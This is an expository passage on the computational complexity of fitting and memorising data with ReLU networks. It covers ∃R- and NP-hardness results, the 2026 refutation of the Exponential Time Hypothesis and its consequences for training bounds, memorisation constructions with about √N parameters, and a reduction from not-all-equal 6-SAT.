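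Fitting ReLU networks is ∃R-complete even for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs, as Bertschinger and colleagues (2022) proved. With one output, deciding whether a perfect fit exists is in NP, as Abrahamsen and colleagues note. The certificate lists the sign of each hidden unit's output weight and the examples on which the unit is active, and a linear program then checks whether weights exist that fit the data. This doesn't work with two outputs because each hidden unit feeds two neurons, so the constraints contain products of unknown weights.

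Abrahamsen and colleagues' theorem is about exact minimisation with exact arithmetic, whereas practical training stops at a small error and stores each weight in 32 bits or fewer. It is therefore doubtful that the theorem explains, as they suggest, why people train networks with backpropagation and not with the solvers that handle large NP-complete problems well. They acknowledge both limitations, and they do not know whether the problem remains ∃R-hard when the error may exceed the minimum by a small ε.

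### Weights with a limited number of bits

*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) requires the weights to be rational numbers whose total length in bits is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the problem. A dataset that only irrational weights can fit perfectly therefore counts as having no perfect fit.

For networks of constant depth, this brings fitting back into NP, since an algorithm can read the weights, run the network and add up the errors. For deep networks, the difficulty depends on the activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its total. Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that fitting is NP-complete if this function is piecewise linear, like ReLU. If it is a polynomial of degree two or more, such as x², the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Most researchers believe that is much harder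 than deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists.

The reason is the length of the numbers inside the network. If the number 2 passes through a chain of 40 neurons that each square their input, the result is 2 to the power 2⁴⁰, which takes about a trillion bits to write down. A ReLU neuron multiplies its input by a weight, which adds only the weight's length to the length of the number. A chain of 40 ReLU neurons with 32-bit weights therefore produces numbers of about 1,300 bits.

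A network that can square can also multiply, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. A deep network of this kind can therefore carry out any sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, and finding one particular bit of the result can be #P-hard. Large numbers alone are not enough for hardness, because a power of two in binary is only a 1 followed by zeros. Doron-Arad and Mossel add examples to the dataset that force the weights to encode a chosen calculation. Their special error function depends on a single bit of the output. With the more common hinge loss, they get a somewhat weaker result.

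Computing a single bit of the gradient, which backpropagation uses to adjust the weights, is #P-hard for these polynomial networks even when all the weights are known. For ReLU networks, one exact step of backpropagation takes polynomial time. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that this contrast may help explain the popularity of ReLU units. But they prove that the problem is back in NP if each neuron rounds its output to a fixed number of bits. Ordinary hardware rounds this way for every activation function, so the hardness result does not distinguish ReLU from the others in practice.

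### The fewest neurons for a given function

So far the architecture has been fixed. Another problem is to find the smallest network that approximates a function we already have, for example as a large network. This problem involves no dataset, but it is NP-hard, as is finding the smallest network that memorises a dataset.

Lee (2026) proved in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that it is NP-hard to compute how many hidden neurons a network with two hidden layers needs to come within a given distance of a target function. The distance is measured by integrating the pth power of the difference between the two functions over the whole input space. The result holds for every fixed number of inputs, every fixed number of outputs and every finite p ≥ 1.

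The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a target function. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the target is so close to zero that a network with no hidden neurons approximates it. If some assignment does, the target needs at least n + 2 hidden neurons, because a network whose hidden layers have at most n neurons each cannot compute any function with a finite, non-zero integral. One of the two hidden layers therefore needs at least n + 1 neurons, and the other needs at least one.

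Estimating the number of neurons to within some factor is also NP-hard, because an algorithm that did so would still have to tell zero from n + 2. The hard part is telling whether the target is almost zero everywhere, not economising on neurons. This is hard even with a single input, because the graph of a deep ReLU network with one input can have exponentially many straight pieces, and a bump may be on any of them.

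### Finer running times and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Unless P = NP, an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it may still have one that takes 2^√n steps. For n = 100 that is about a thousand steps, compared with 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ. To exclude such algorithms, researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cv) steps on some formulas with v variables. Reductions from 3-SAT then gave similar lower bounds for other problems.

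AI models disproved ETH in October 2026. The first announcement was OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude had found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, both algorithms solve 3-SAT in time

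2^O(v · log log v / √(log v))

Both also count the satisfying assignments and work for clauses of any fixed length. Both companies have also published proofs in Lean, though OpenAI's Lean proof has a slightly weaker bound.

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than v, but that is enough to refute ETH. If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms in base 2, the factor log log v / √(log v) is about 1.05 for 1,000 variables, which is no saving. For 2¹⁰⁰ variables it is still 0.66. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's approach needs at least about 2^6000 variables to gain anything on general formulas. For comparison, the observable universe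 has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

The NP-hardness results above do not depend on ETH. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would need an exponent proportional to log v, and the new exponent is close to v. But several finer bounds on training did assume ETH or something stronger:

- Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2022) used ETH to show that finding the best single ReLU takes time N^(cn) for some constant c > 0, so that trying all the splits is essentially optimal. Brand and colleagues called their own algorithm essentially optimal for a single neuron on the strength of this bound.
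- Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote used ETH to derive a similar bound for separation by two hyperplanes, the problem at the heart of the three-neuron theorem.
- Goel and colleagues based some of their bounds in terms of ε on Gap-ETH. Under Gap-ETH, exponential time is necessary even to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a fixed share of the clauses. Gap-ETH implies ETH, so it is false too.

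Goel and colleagues based other bounds on a new assumption, that it takes exponential time to approximate the densest subgraph with a given number of vertices. This assumption is also false for sparse graphs, where the number of edges is proportional to the number of vertices. The problem can be written as a 3-SAT formula whose size is proportional to the graph's, so the new algorithms solve it in less than exponential time.

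A lower bound that was proved assuming ETH may still be true now that ETH has been refuted, as Lance Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but some of these bounds are false. ETH implied that no algorithm with running time 2^o(k) · n^O(1) exists for Cluster Editing, the problem of turning a graph of n vertices into separate cliques by changing at most k edges. Here o(k) stands for anything that grows more slowly than k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such an algorithm, built on the new algorithms for 3-SAT.

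The new algorithms speed up fitting only on special datasets, such as those of the three-neuron reduction when every set has three elements. Splitting a set {a, b, c} amounts to satisfying two clauses, (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c), so n elements give a formula with n variables. The new algorithms can therefore decide in less than exponential time whether the network can fit these datasets. For general data, a formula would have to describe the network's arithmetic on all N examples, which takes so many variables that trying all the splits is faster. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, which the new algorithms don't speed up.

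A weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt (1990), can replace ETH. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(v^0.99), or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues transfer the bound to other problems, including set splitting with three-element sets, and the reduction from set splitting to the three-neuron problem adds only three inputs. So under this hypothesis, no algorithm can decide in time 2^(n^0.99) whether a three-neuron network can fit the given data.

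This hypothesis cannot distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor. In *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Molter (2026) recovers many such distinctions for graph problems by assuming that FPT and W[1] differ. Molter also describes a stronger assumption, due to Szeider, about finding a clique with one vertex from each row of a graph whose vertices are arranged in s rows of s. Trying every selection takes about 2^(s log s) steps, and Szeider assumes that no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than s log s. It follows that finding a clique of size s among M vertices takes more than F(s) · M^o(s) steps for any computable function F. If a reduction from this clique problem produces data with n proportional to s and N polynomial in M, the N^(cn) bound for training holds again, under an assumption that the new algorithms do not refute.

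In the table, a result with "P ≠ NP" beside it means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under that assumption.

| Setting | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit, n grows; 99% correct is possible, 51% is enough | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| One ReLU, n grows, least squared error | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Sum of k ≥ 2 ReLUs, n grows, perfect fit possible | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Several classes of network, error within a fixed distance of the best | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
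| One hidden layer, n = 2, k grows | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| One hidden layer of ReLUs, one output, n and k fixed | Solvable in time 2^k · N^(nk) times a polynomial | None |
| Best single ReLU, n in the exponent of N | Unavoidable (W[1]-hard) | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Best single ReLU, time at least N^(cn) | Original proof no longer applies | ETH, now false |
| One hidden layer of ReLUs, n = 2, two outputs, exact real weights | ∃R-complete; not in NP | NP ≠ ∃R |
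| Deep ReLU network, weights of bounded length | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Deep network with polynomial units, weights of bounded length | #P-hard; not in NP | The polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes above NP, does not collapse |
| Fewest neurons in two hidden ReLU layers to approximate a given function, any fixed n | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |

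## Is memorising data easy when the network may be large?

Yes. All the hard fitting problems above limit the network in advance. If the number of hidden neurons may grow with the number of examples, a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a network that fits them, provided that no point appears with two different labels. But such a network may do no better than random guessing on new data.

### One ReLU unit per example

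The three-neuron reduction turns the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} into seven examples with three inputs, and no overlap of two half-spaces fits them. A larger network fits them in three steps:

1. Project every point onto a line, here by computing z = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃. This must give each example its own value of z.
2. Sort the examples by z and draw straight segments through their targets, +1 for positive and −1 for negative.
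3. Build that zigzag out of ReLU units. ReLU(z − b) is zero up to b and then rises with slope 1, so adding a multiple of it changes the slope at b and leaves everything to the left of b alone.

| z | Point | Target | Slope to the next point | Output weight of the unit starting here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,0) | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (0,1,0) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (1,1,0) | 1 | −2 | −4 |
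| 4 | (0,0,1) | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | (1,0,1) | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | (0,1,1) | 1 | | |

Each output weight is the change in slope at that point. Together with an output bias of 1, the six units compute

1 − 2ReLU(z) + 2ReLU(z − 1) + 2ReLU(z − 2) − 4ReLU(z − 3) + 4ReLU(z − 4) − 2ReLU(z − 5)

At z = 4, for example, this is 1 − 8 + 6 + 4 − 4 = −1, as required.

The network has 16 parameters: three projection weights, six thresholds, six output weights and one output bias. In general, the count is 2N + n − 1. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with a network of 2N + n parameters that can represent any labelling. These counts include the projection weights only once. If every hidden unit keeps its own copy, the example needs 31 parameters.

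The weights 1, 2 and 4 work because they make z the value of the point read as a binary number. For other data, an algorithm can try the weights 1, t, t², …, tⁿ⁻¹ for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two different points get the same z only if t is a root of a certain non-zero polynomial of degree at most n − 1, which has at most n − 1 roots. The N examples form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so fewer than nN²/2 values of t can fail, and the search ends in polynomial time. A random t from the first nN² values works with probability at least 1/2. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs, the remaining steps take only about 100,000 multiplications to project the points, a sort and a few operations per example.

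### Getting below one parameter per example

Other early constructions use fewer neurons but not fewer parameters. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that a three-layer network with about √N hidden neurons can memorise most datasets of N points. The network still has about N weights, because it connects √N neurons to √N others.

If the targets can be any real numbers, a ReLU network needs at least N parameters to memorise N points. The N targets can vary independently, so the possible target lists fill an N-dimensional region. The network's outputs on N fixed points are a continuous, piecewise polynomial function of its p parameters, so they form a set of dimension at most p, which can cover the whole region only if p is at least N. Sontag proved that the number of parameters must still be of order N with only two labels, if the network must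 be able to memorise every possible set of N points.

That bound relies on points that lie extremely close together. If the points are reasonably far apart and the labels come from a finite list, fewer parameters can be enough. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (2020), by Sejun Park and colleagues, reduced the number to about N^(2/3). *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, reduced it to about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network stores many examples in the digits of a single weight.

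**Projection.** The first neuron again maps every point to a number, but now the numbers must also be well separated. Projecting onto a random direction rarely shrinks the distance between two points by a large factor, so some direction preserves at least a fraction of order 1/(N²√n) of the distance between every pair. After scaling, any two projected points are at least 2 apart, so their whole-number parts differ. These whole numbers are short, since their length in bits grows only with the logarithm of N, n and the inverse of the smallest distance.

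To pack the data, the construction sorts the projected points, cuts them into blocks, and writes each block's positions one after another as a single long number u and its labels as another, w. For example, a block with four points at positions 12, 17, 23 and 31, labelled 3, 1, 4 and 1, has u = 12172331 and w = 3141. A chain of neurons, with a few layers per block, works out which block an input belongs to and passes on the input with that block's u and w.

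**Extraction.** The last part of the network reads u and w from the left. For an input at 23.4, it first splits off 12 and 3. Since 12 does not match the input, it adds nothing to the output. It does the same with 17 and 1. The next pair is 23 and 4, and 23 matches, so it adds 4. The last pair does not match, so the output is 4, the right label.

ReLU units can split off digits, which is easiest to see in binary. Let v be a number between 0 and 1 with m binary digits. Its first digit is 1 exactly when v ≥ 1/2. A number below 1/2 with m digits is at most 1/2 − g, where g = 2^(−m), so the digit equals

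(ReLU(v − 1/2 + g) − ReLU(v − 1/2)) / g

Doubling v and subtracting this digit moves the next digit to the front. Vardi and colleagues do the same by repeatedly applying a triangle-shaped function. Both methods use a constant number of neurons per digit.

The block search uses about as many neurons as there are blocks, and the extraction uses about as many as there are digits in one block. With about √N blocks of about √N points each, each step needs about √N neurons, times logarithmic factors. The network is very deep but only 12 neurons wide.

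But the constants are large. For a million examples with 50-bit positions, the formulas in Vardi and colleagues' proof give about 47,000 layers. If these were fully connected layers of 12 neurons, the network would have about seven million parameters, compared with two million for the zigzag. So the saving appears only with larger datasets.

The weights are also very long, with u alone taking about 11,000 bits in this example. Long weights are unavoidable when there are few of them, because a fixed architecture with p weights of B bits each can compute at most 2^(pB) functions, while N points have 2^N possible labellings with two labels. To fit every labelling, pB must be at least N. With 32-bit weights, a million examples with arbitrary labels need at least 31,250 weights. The construction still takes polynomial time, because the weights are only polynomially long.

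### Why the square root of N is the floor

If a network can memorise every labelling of some set of N points, its VC dimension is by definition at least N. A ReLU network with p parameters has VC dimension at most about p², so it needs at least about √N parameters to do this.

The p² comes from a counting argument. When the N points are fixed and the parameters vary, each hidden neuron is either active or inactive on each point. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network's output on each point is a polynomial in the parameters. A classical bound on how many sign patterns a list of polynomials can produce then limits the number of labellings. Applying it layer by layer shows that the logarithm of that number is at most about p times the depth, up to logarithmic factors. To produce all 2^N labellings, p times the depth must therefore be at least about N. Since every layer has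 at least one parameter, the depth is at most p, so p² must be at least about N.

The same inequality implies that a network of depth L needs about N/L parameters, and Vardi and colleagues give a construction that matches this for any depth up to √N, again ignoring logarithms. A million examples need about 100,000 parameters at depth 10 and about 1,000 at depth 1,000. Yang and Yang extended this to networks whose width and depth can both vary. They also showed that if the smallest distance between points shrinks exponentially with N, the network needs about N parameters at any depth.

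The lower bound on the number of parameters applies to an architecture that must fit every possible labelling of the examples. A particular dataset may need far fewer. If a single hyperplane separates the two labels, one threshold unit with n + 1 parameters fits any number of examples.

### Memorising sampled data

Vardi and colleagues assume a minimum distance between every two points, but independent draws from a distribution can be arbitrarily close together. Yu and colleagues require only that points with *opposite* labels be at least a distance c apart. The inputs lie in a cube of side 1.

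Their network stores only the positions of the positive examples. It outputs "positive" if the input's position matches a stored one and "negative" otherwise. Two positive examples can therefore be arbitrarily close together, since it doesn't matter which one the input matches. The network has width 6 and depth of order √N · ln(Nn/c). Its number of parameters is of the same order, excluding the n weights of the first neuron.

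The algorithm's only random step is finding the projection. It draws a random direction and checks whether all pairs with opposite labels stay far enough apart. For each pair, the chance of failure is less than 1/(2N²), and there are fewer than N² pairs, so the direction works more than half the time. If it doesn't, the algorithm draws again. The other steps are deterministic and take polynomial time.

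### A perfect fit with poor predictions

The zigzag construction can fit the data and still be wrong on many new points. In the square example from the first section, projecting with z = x₁ + 2x₂ puts the four corners at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the resulting network is right on 87.5% of new points. Projecting with z = x₁ − 2x₂ also puts the corners at four different positions, but the resulting network is right on only 37.5%. Both networks fit the training data, so we cannot use that data to choose between the projections.

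Four examples are very few, but Yu and colleagues proved two theorems in which no amount of data solves the problem.

**Networks of fixed width.** For any width w, there is a distribution on which every network of width at most w is at most 51% accurate, whatever the sample size. The proof uses the fact that the first layer passes on at most w weighted sums of the n inputs, so the network must give the same label to any two points that agree on those sums.

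The positive points fill a ball, and the negative points fill a thin shell around it. If the ball has radius r, the shell lies between radius 2^(1/n) · r and radius 3^(1/n) · r, which gives it the same volume as the ball. Points are equally likely to come from anywhere in the two regions, so half of them are positive.

The points that share the same values of the w sums form a slice with n − w dimensions, and the network gives them all the same label. When n is much larger than w, losing w dimensions hardly changes the ratio of the shell's volume to the ball's, so every slice that meets the ball contains at least 99% as much shell as ball. Whichever label the network gives these slices, it is wrong on almost half of their points. Over all the slices, these errors make up at least 49% of the distribution.

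The proof works once 3^(w/n) is less than 1.001, so n must be at least about 1,100 times w. The memorising networks described above all depend on a single projection of the input, so the proof covers them once the data has about 1,100 dimensions. Yu and colleagues summarise the result as requiring the width to be at least the dimension of the data, but the theorem excludes only a width that stays fixed while n grows, not every width below n.

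The distribution is also extreme. For w = 6 it has about 6,600 inputs, and the gap between ball and shell is about 0.00005. A good classifier must therefore measure the distance from the centre more precisely than most real tasks require.

This is consistent with the VC guarantee, under which a small network that fits enough data predicts well. A network of fixed width must get deeper to keep fitting ever larger samples from this distribution, and its VC dimension grows with its depth.

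**Networks with about √N parameters.** The second theorem covers a much wider range of distributions. It requires points with opposite labels to be at least c apart and the density to be bounded, so that no small region holds too much of the probability. Then for every sample of any size N, some network with about n + √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, memorises the sample but has an accuracy of at most 51%.

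The bad network is a variation on the one that stores only positive examples. It outputs "negative" for every point that doesn't match a stored example, so its performance on new data depends on how many new points match by accident. Yu and colleagues choose the direction and stretch the line so far that fewer than 1% of new points land near any training example. This stretching adds only a few digits to each stored position.

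More than 99% of new points therefore match nothing, and the network gives them all the same label. The construction stores the training examples of a class that contains at least half of these points, and gives every unmatched point the opposite label. The network is then wrong on at least 49% of new points, even allowing for the few that fall between blocks, where the stored numbers come out garbled. It still labels all the training examples correctly, because those of the stored class match and the others lie too far away to match.

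If one class makes up 90% of the distribution, the same method gives an accuracy of only about 11%. The density condition is necessary because, when a distribution puts all its probability on a few points, new draws repeat old ones and a network that memorises those points also predicts well.

The theorem shows that at least one memorising network of this size is bad, not that all of them are. In the square, the two zigzags have the same number of parameters but very different accuracies. The theorem does mean that a perfect fit with about √N parameters is not evidence of good predictions, and the VC bound gives the same threshold. A network with p parameters may have a VC dimension of about p², and the bound guarantees good predictions only when N is well above that. The guarantee therefore fails at p ≈ √N, which is also the size at which a network can begin to fit arbitrary labels.

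The guarantee covers networks that fit the sample with far fewer than √N parameters. For the distributions that Yu and colleagues consider, such networks exist once N is large enough, but none of the constructions above is designed to find them.

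## Why is the smallest memorising network NP-hard to find?

For many sources of data, the VC generalisation guarantee applies to the smallest networks that fit a large sample. But Yu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find these networks. Their proof turns a logical formula into a dataset that a network with n + 8 parameters can fit only if the formula has a solution.

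### A fixed size for samples of every size

The *memorisation parameter complexity* of a distribution D, written N_D, is the smallest number of parameters with which ReLU networks can memorise samples of every size from D, with probability 1. Different samples may need different networks, but none needs more than N_D parameters. The networks are fully connected, and the count includes every weight and bias, even those that equal zero.

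In the square example from the first section, where points are positive when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, N_D is 9. A network with two hidden ReLU units has nine parameters and labels every point correctly. A smaller network can have only one neuron in each hidden layer, so its output changes sign at most once as the input moves in any fixed direction. It therefore cannot be positive on a strip and negative on both sides. If the labels are random coin flips instead, no finite number of parameters is enough, because a network with p parameters can fit arbitrary labels on only about p² points.

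Yu and colleagues prove that N_D is finite whenever points with opposite labels are at least a distance c apart. To see why, cut the unit cube into a grid of cells with side s, so small that two touching cells together are less than c across. A negative point then never shares a cell with a positive point, or lies in a cell that touches one. Mark every cell that can contain a positive point, and build a bump for each marked cell out of ReLU units:

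1. For each coordinate, two units in the first layer measure how far the input lies below or above the cell's range.
2. One unit in the second layer adds up these distances, divides by s, subtracts the result from 1 and outputs what is left if it is positive.

The bump equals 1 inside its cell and 0 in every cell that does not touch it. The output neuron adds up the bumps and subtracts 1/2, so the output is at least 1/2 at every positive point and exactly −1/2 at every negative one. This network labels the whole distribution correctly, so it fits every sample. Its size depends on the grid, not on N.

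Yu and colleagues' own proof covers the distribution with small balls and uses robust memorisation, in which the network keeps the same label throughout each ball. According to *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), robust memorisation takes no more parameters than ordinary memorisation while the balls are small compared with the gap between the labels, and more as the balls grow. Smaller balls can therefore need fewer parameters for the same number of balls, but it takes more of them to cover the distribution.

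The number of grid cells is finite but can be enormous. With c = 0.5, a grid of 6 × 6 cells is fine enough for n = 2, but n = 10 needs 13 cells along each side, or about 10¹¹ in all. Better constructions cannot always avoid exponential growth in n. The n-dimensional cube has a set of at least 2^(0.18n) corners that are far apart, since any two of them differ in at least a quarter of their coordinates. By the counting argument of the previous section, some labelling of these corners needs about 2^(0.09n) parameters. Yu and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, every memorising network that generalises also has a number of parameters exponential in n.

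### How much data the smallest networks need

By the VC bound, once N exceeds N_D²/ε by a modest factor, every network that fits the sample with at most N_D parameters almost certainly has an error rate below ε. An algorithm that always returned such a network would generalise from about N_D² examples. It would not need to know N_D, since it could return the smallest network that fits.

Yu and colleagues also prove that no memorisation algorithm can succeed on every distribution with many fewer than N_D² examples, even with unlimited computing time. Suppose that D picks one of m well-separated points at random, where m is larger than n², and that a coin flip fixed each point's label beforehand. The construction of Vardi and colleagues fits any labelling of these points with about √m parameters, ignoring logarithms, so N_D is at most about √m. A sample of m/2 examples includes at most half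 of the points and gives no information about the labels of the rest, so any rule gets only half of those right on average. For at least one labelling, the expected accuracy is then at most 75%. A method that works for every distribution therefore needs on the order of m examples, which is at least about N_D² up to logarithmic factors.

Many distributions need far fewer examples than the bound. If a hyperplane separates the labels, N_D is at most n + 3. The bound is then roughly n² examples, but the VC dimension of a single threshold unit shows that about n/ε are enough. The square of N_D is the right order only for distributions whose smallest networks are very deep.

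Each picture in the image collection CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, so n = 3,072. A single fully connected neuron then has 3,073 parameters, so N_D is at least 3,073 and N_D² is more than 9.4 million, but the collection has only 50,000 training images. With that many examples, the general bound could cover only networks with fewer than about 224 parameters, too few to connect even one neuron to every colour value. The finer bound, parameters times layers, is lower for shallow networks, at about 9,000 for three layers and 3,080 parameters. But a network with a single neuron in its first layer is very unlikely to be able to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and nobody knows the true N_D for such a task.

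### Clauses whose entries must differ

The hardness proof is easiest to follow if it starts from *not-all-equal 6-SAT*. Each clause lists six entries, each a variable or its negation, and an assignment satisfies the clause if at least one entry is true and at least one is false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause.

Yu and colleagues start instead from a problem that Megiddo called reversible 6-SAT. Megiddo defines a formula as reversible if negating every variable does not change whether it is satisfiable. Every formula is reversible in this sense, because flipping all the truth values turns a solution of the original into a solution of the negated copy, and vice versa. The proof needs the stronger condition that, for each clause, the formula also contains a partner clause with every literal negated. A clause and its partner are both true exactly when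 the clause's six literals do not all have the same truth value.

Megiddo's translation from 3-SAT, which puts "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true" in place of each variable x, does produce such pairs. The clause (x or not y or z) becomes eight clauses with six entries each, which pair up into four not-all-equal clauses:

- x₁, x₂, not y₁, y₂, z₁, z₂
- x₁, x₂, not y₁, y₂, not z₁, not z₂
- x₁, x₂, y₁, not y₂, z₁, z₂
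- x₁, x₂, y₁, not y₂, not z₁, not z₂

The original clause is false only when x is false, y is true and z is false, which means that x₁ = x₂, y₁ ≠ y₂ and z₁ = z₂. Eight assignments of the six new variables have this form, and each makes all the entries of exactly one of the four clauses equal. Every other assignment satisfies all four. So not-all-equal 6-SAT is NP-hard.

### Turning the clauses into data

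The dataset has one input for each variable, so n is the number of variables:

- For each variable j, the two points with 1 or −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere are positive.
- For each variable j, the two points with 1.1 or −1.1 in position j and 0 elsewhere are negative.
- For each clause, one point is positive. It has 1/4 in the position of each variable that the clause contains, −1/4 in the position of each variable that the clause contains in negated form, and 0 elsewhere.

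Some coordinates lie outside the unit cube that Yu and colleagues use for their inputs. Shifting and shrinking all the points together moves them inside, and changing the first layer's weights and biases compensates for this. Points with opposite labels are still at least 1/22 apart for every n, so the hardness does not come from such points getting closer together as n grows.

Suppose that an assignment satisfies every clause. Set w_j = 1 if variable j is true and w_j = −1 if it is false, and use this network:

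z = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + 3)

output = 1.05 − ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z)

The output is 1.05 minus the distance between z and 3, so it is positive when z lies between 1.95 and 4.05. The positive points on the axes give z = 2 or z = 4, and the negative ones give 1.9 or 4.1. At a clause's point, each true entry adds 1/4 to z and each false entry subtracts 1/4. Since at least one entry is true and at least one is false, these contributions sum to between −1 and 1, which puts z between 2 and 4. So the network labels every example correctly.

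The first neuron has n weights and a bias, the next two neurons have a weight and a bias each, and the output neuron has two weights and a bias. The total is (n + 1) + 4 + 3 = n + 8 parameters. These weights and biases are all short numbers, unlike the very long weights in the constructions with √N parameters.

In a small case, n = 6 and the only clause consists of variables 1 to 5 and the negation of variable 6. The dataset has 25 examples. If all six variables are true, the clause has five true entries and one false entry, as required. If variable 6 is false and the others are true, all six entries are true, which violates the clause.

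| Examples | Label | z, all variables true | Output | z, only variable 6 false | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points at 1 or −1 on an axis | positive | 2 or 4 | 0.05 | 2 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 12 points at 1.1 or −1.1 on an axis | negative | 1.9 or 4.1 | −0.05 | 1.9 or 4.1 | −0.05 |
| (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, −¼) | positive | 4 | 0.05 | 4.5 | −0.45 |

The good assignment gives a network with 14 parameters that fits all 25 examples. The bad assignment gives a network that mislabels the clause's point. Of the 64 possible assignments, only the bad one and its opposite fail.

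A network with one hidden layer needs more than 14 parameters. One hidden unit is too few, because the labels along each axis run negative, positive, positive, negative, and one unit allows at most one sign change. Two hidden units can fit the data by computing 1.05 − ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x). Each unit has six weights and a bias, and the output neuron has three parameters, for a total of 17. The 14-parameter network needs three fewer because its extra layer lets it compute the projection w·x only once.

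### Why fitting the data solves the formula

The reduction also needs the converse: if any network with at most n + 8 parameters fits the data, some assignment satisfies every clause.

Such a network has only one neuron in its first hidden layer, because two would bring the total to at least 2n + 5 parameters, which is more than n + 8 when n is 6 or more. The output therefore depends on the input only through the sum t = w·x. The first neuron uses n + 1 parameters, which leaves seven. A second layer of two neurons and an output neuron use all seven. Every other network within the limit has one neuron in each hidden layer or no hidden layer.

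As t increases, the output changes sign at most twice. With one neuron per layer, the output is monotone, so it changes sign at most once. With two neurons in the second layer, the output has at most three straight pieces after the first neuron's kink. Three sign changes would need the slopes of these pieces to alternate in sign, but two ReLU units cannot produce such slopes. If both units are active on the same side of their kinks, one of the outer pieces is flat. If they are active on opposite sides, the middle slope is either zero or the sum of the two outer slopes, so it cannot have the opposite sign to both.

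The points on axis j give t = ±w_j for the positive examples and t = ±1.1w_j for the negative ones. The weight w_j cannot be zero, since all four points would then get the same output. From left to right the labels are negative, positive, positive and negative, which already takes two changes of sign. The values of t with a positive output therefore form a single interval, which contains ±w_j but not ±1.1w_j for every j.

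Let r be the smallest of the sizes |w_j|. The interval then lies strictly between −1.1r and 1.1r. Call variable j true if w_j is positive and false if it is negative. At the point of a clause, t is a quarter of the sum of six numbers, one for each entry of the clause. Each number is at least r in size, and is positive if its entry is true and negative if its entry is false. If all six entries were true, t would be at least 1.5r, and if all six were false, t would be at most −1.5r. Neither case can occur, because the clause's point is a positive example and so t must lie inside the interval there. The assignment therefore satisfies every clause.

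Placing two positive and two negative points on each axis is the technique Megiddo used for separation by two hyperplanes, with distances 1 and 1.1 in place of 1/7 and 1/6. The two edges of the strip serve the same purpose as the two half-spaces.

### From a dataset to a distribution

The reduction produces a list of M examples, but N_D is defined for a distribution, so we let D pick one of the M examples uniformly at random. If the formula has a solution, a network with n + 8 parameters fits every possible sample, so N_D is at most n + 8.

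Now suppose that some polynomial-time algorithm memorises every sample and, with probability 1, returns a network with at most N_D parameters. A sample of M draws contains each example exactly once with probability M!/M^M. For the 25 examples above, this is about one in six billion, but it is not zero, so the bound on parameters must hold for such a sample too. We can then run the algorithm on the list of M examples and count the parameters of the network it returns. If the formula has a solution, the count is at most n + 8. Otherwise, every network that fits the examples has more than n + 8 parameters. The algorithm would decide not-all-equal 6-SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

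A small change to the argument removes its dependence on an unlikely sample. Suppose the algorithm meets its guarantee on only 99% of samples. If we draw about M·(ln M + 5) examples from D (205 in the small case), the sample contains all M examples at least once with probability above 99%. We then run the algorithm and answer yes only if its network has at most n + 8 parameters and fits all M examples. This procedure never gives a false yes, and when the correct answer is yes, it returns yes about 98% of the time. Such an algorithm therefore cannot exist unless RP = NP.

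### Three more parameters make the problem easy

The reduction shows that it is hard to find a network with at most N_D parameters. It does not show that it is hard to find one with slightly more. On these datasets, the following network with n + 11 parameters is always right, whether or not the formula has a solution:

z = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ + 2)

output = 3·ReLU(z − 0.9) − 2·ReLU(z − 2) + 2·ReLU(3.1 − z) − 4.45

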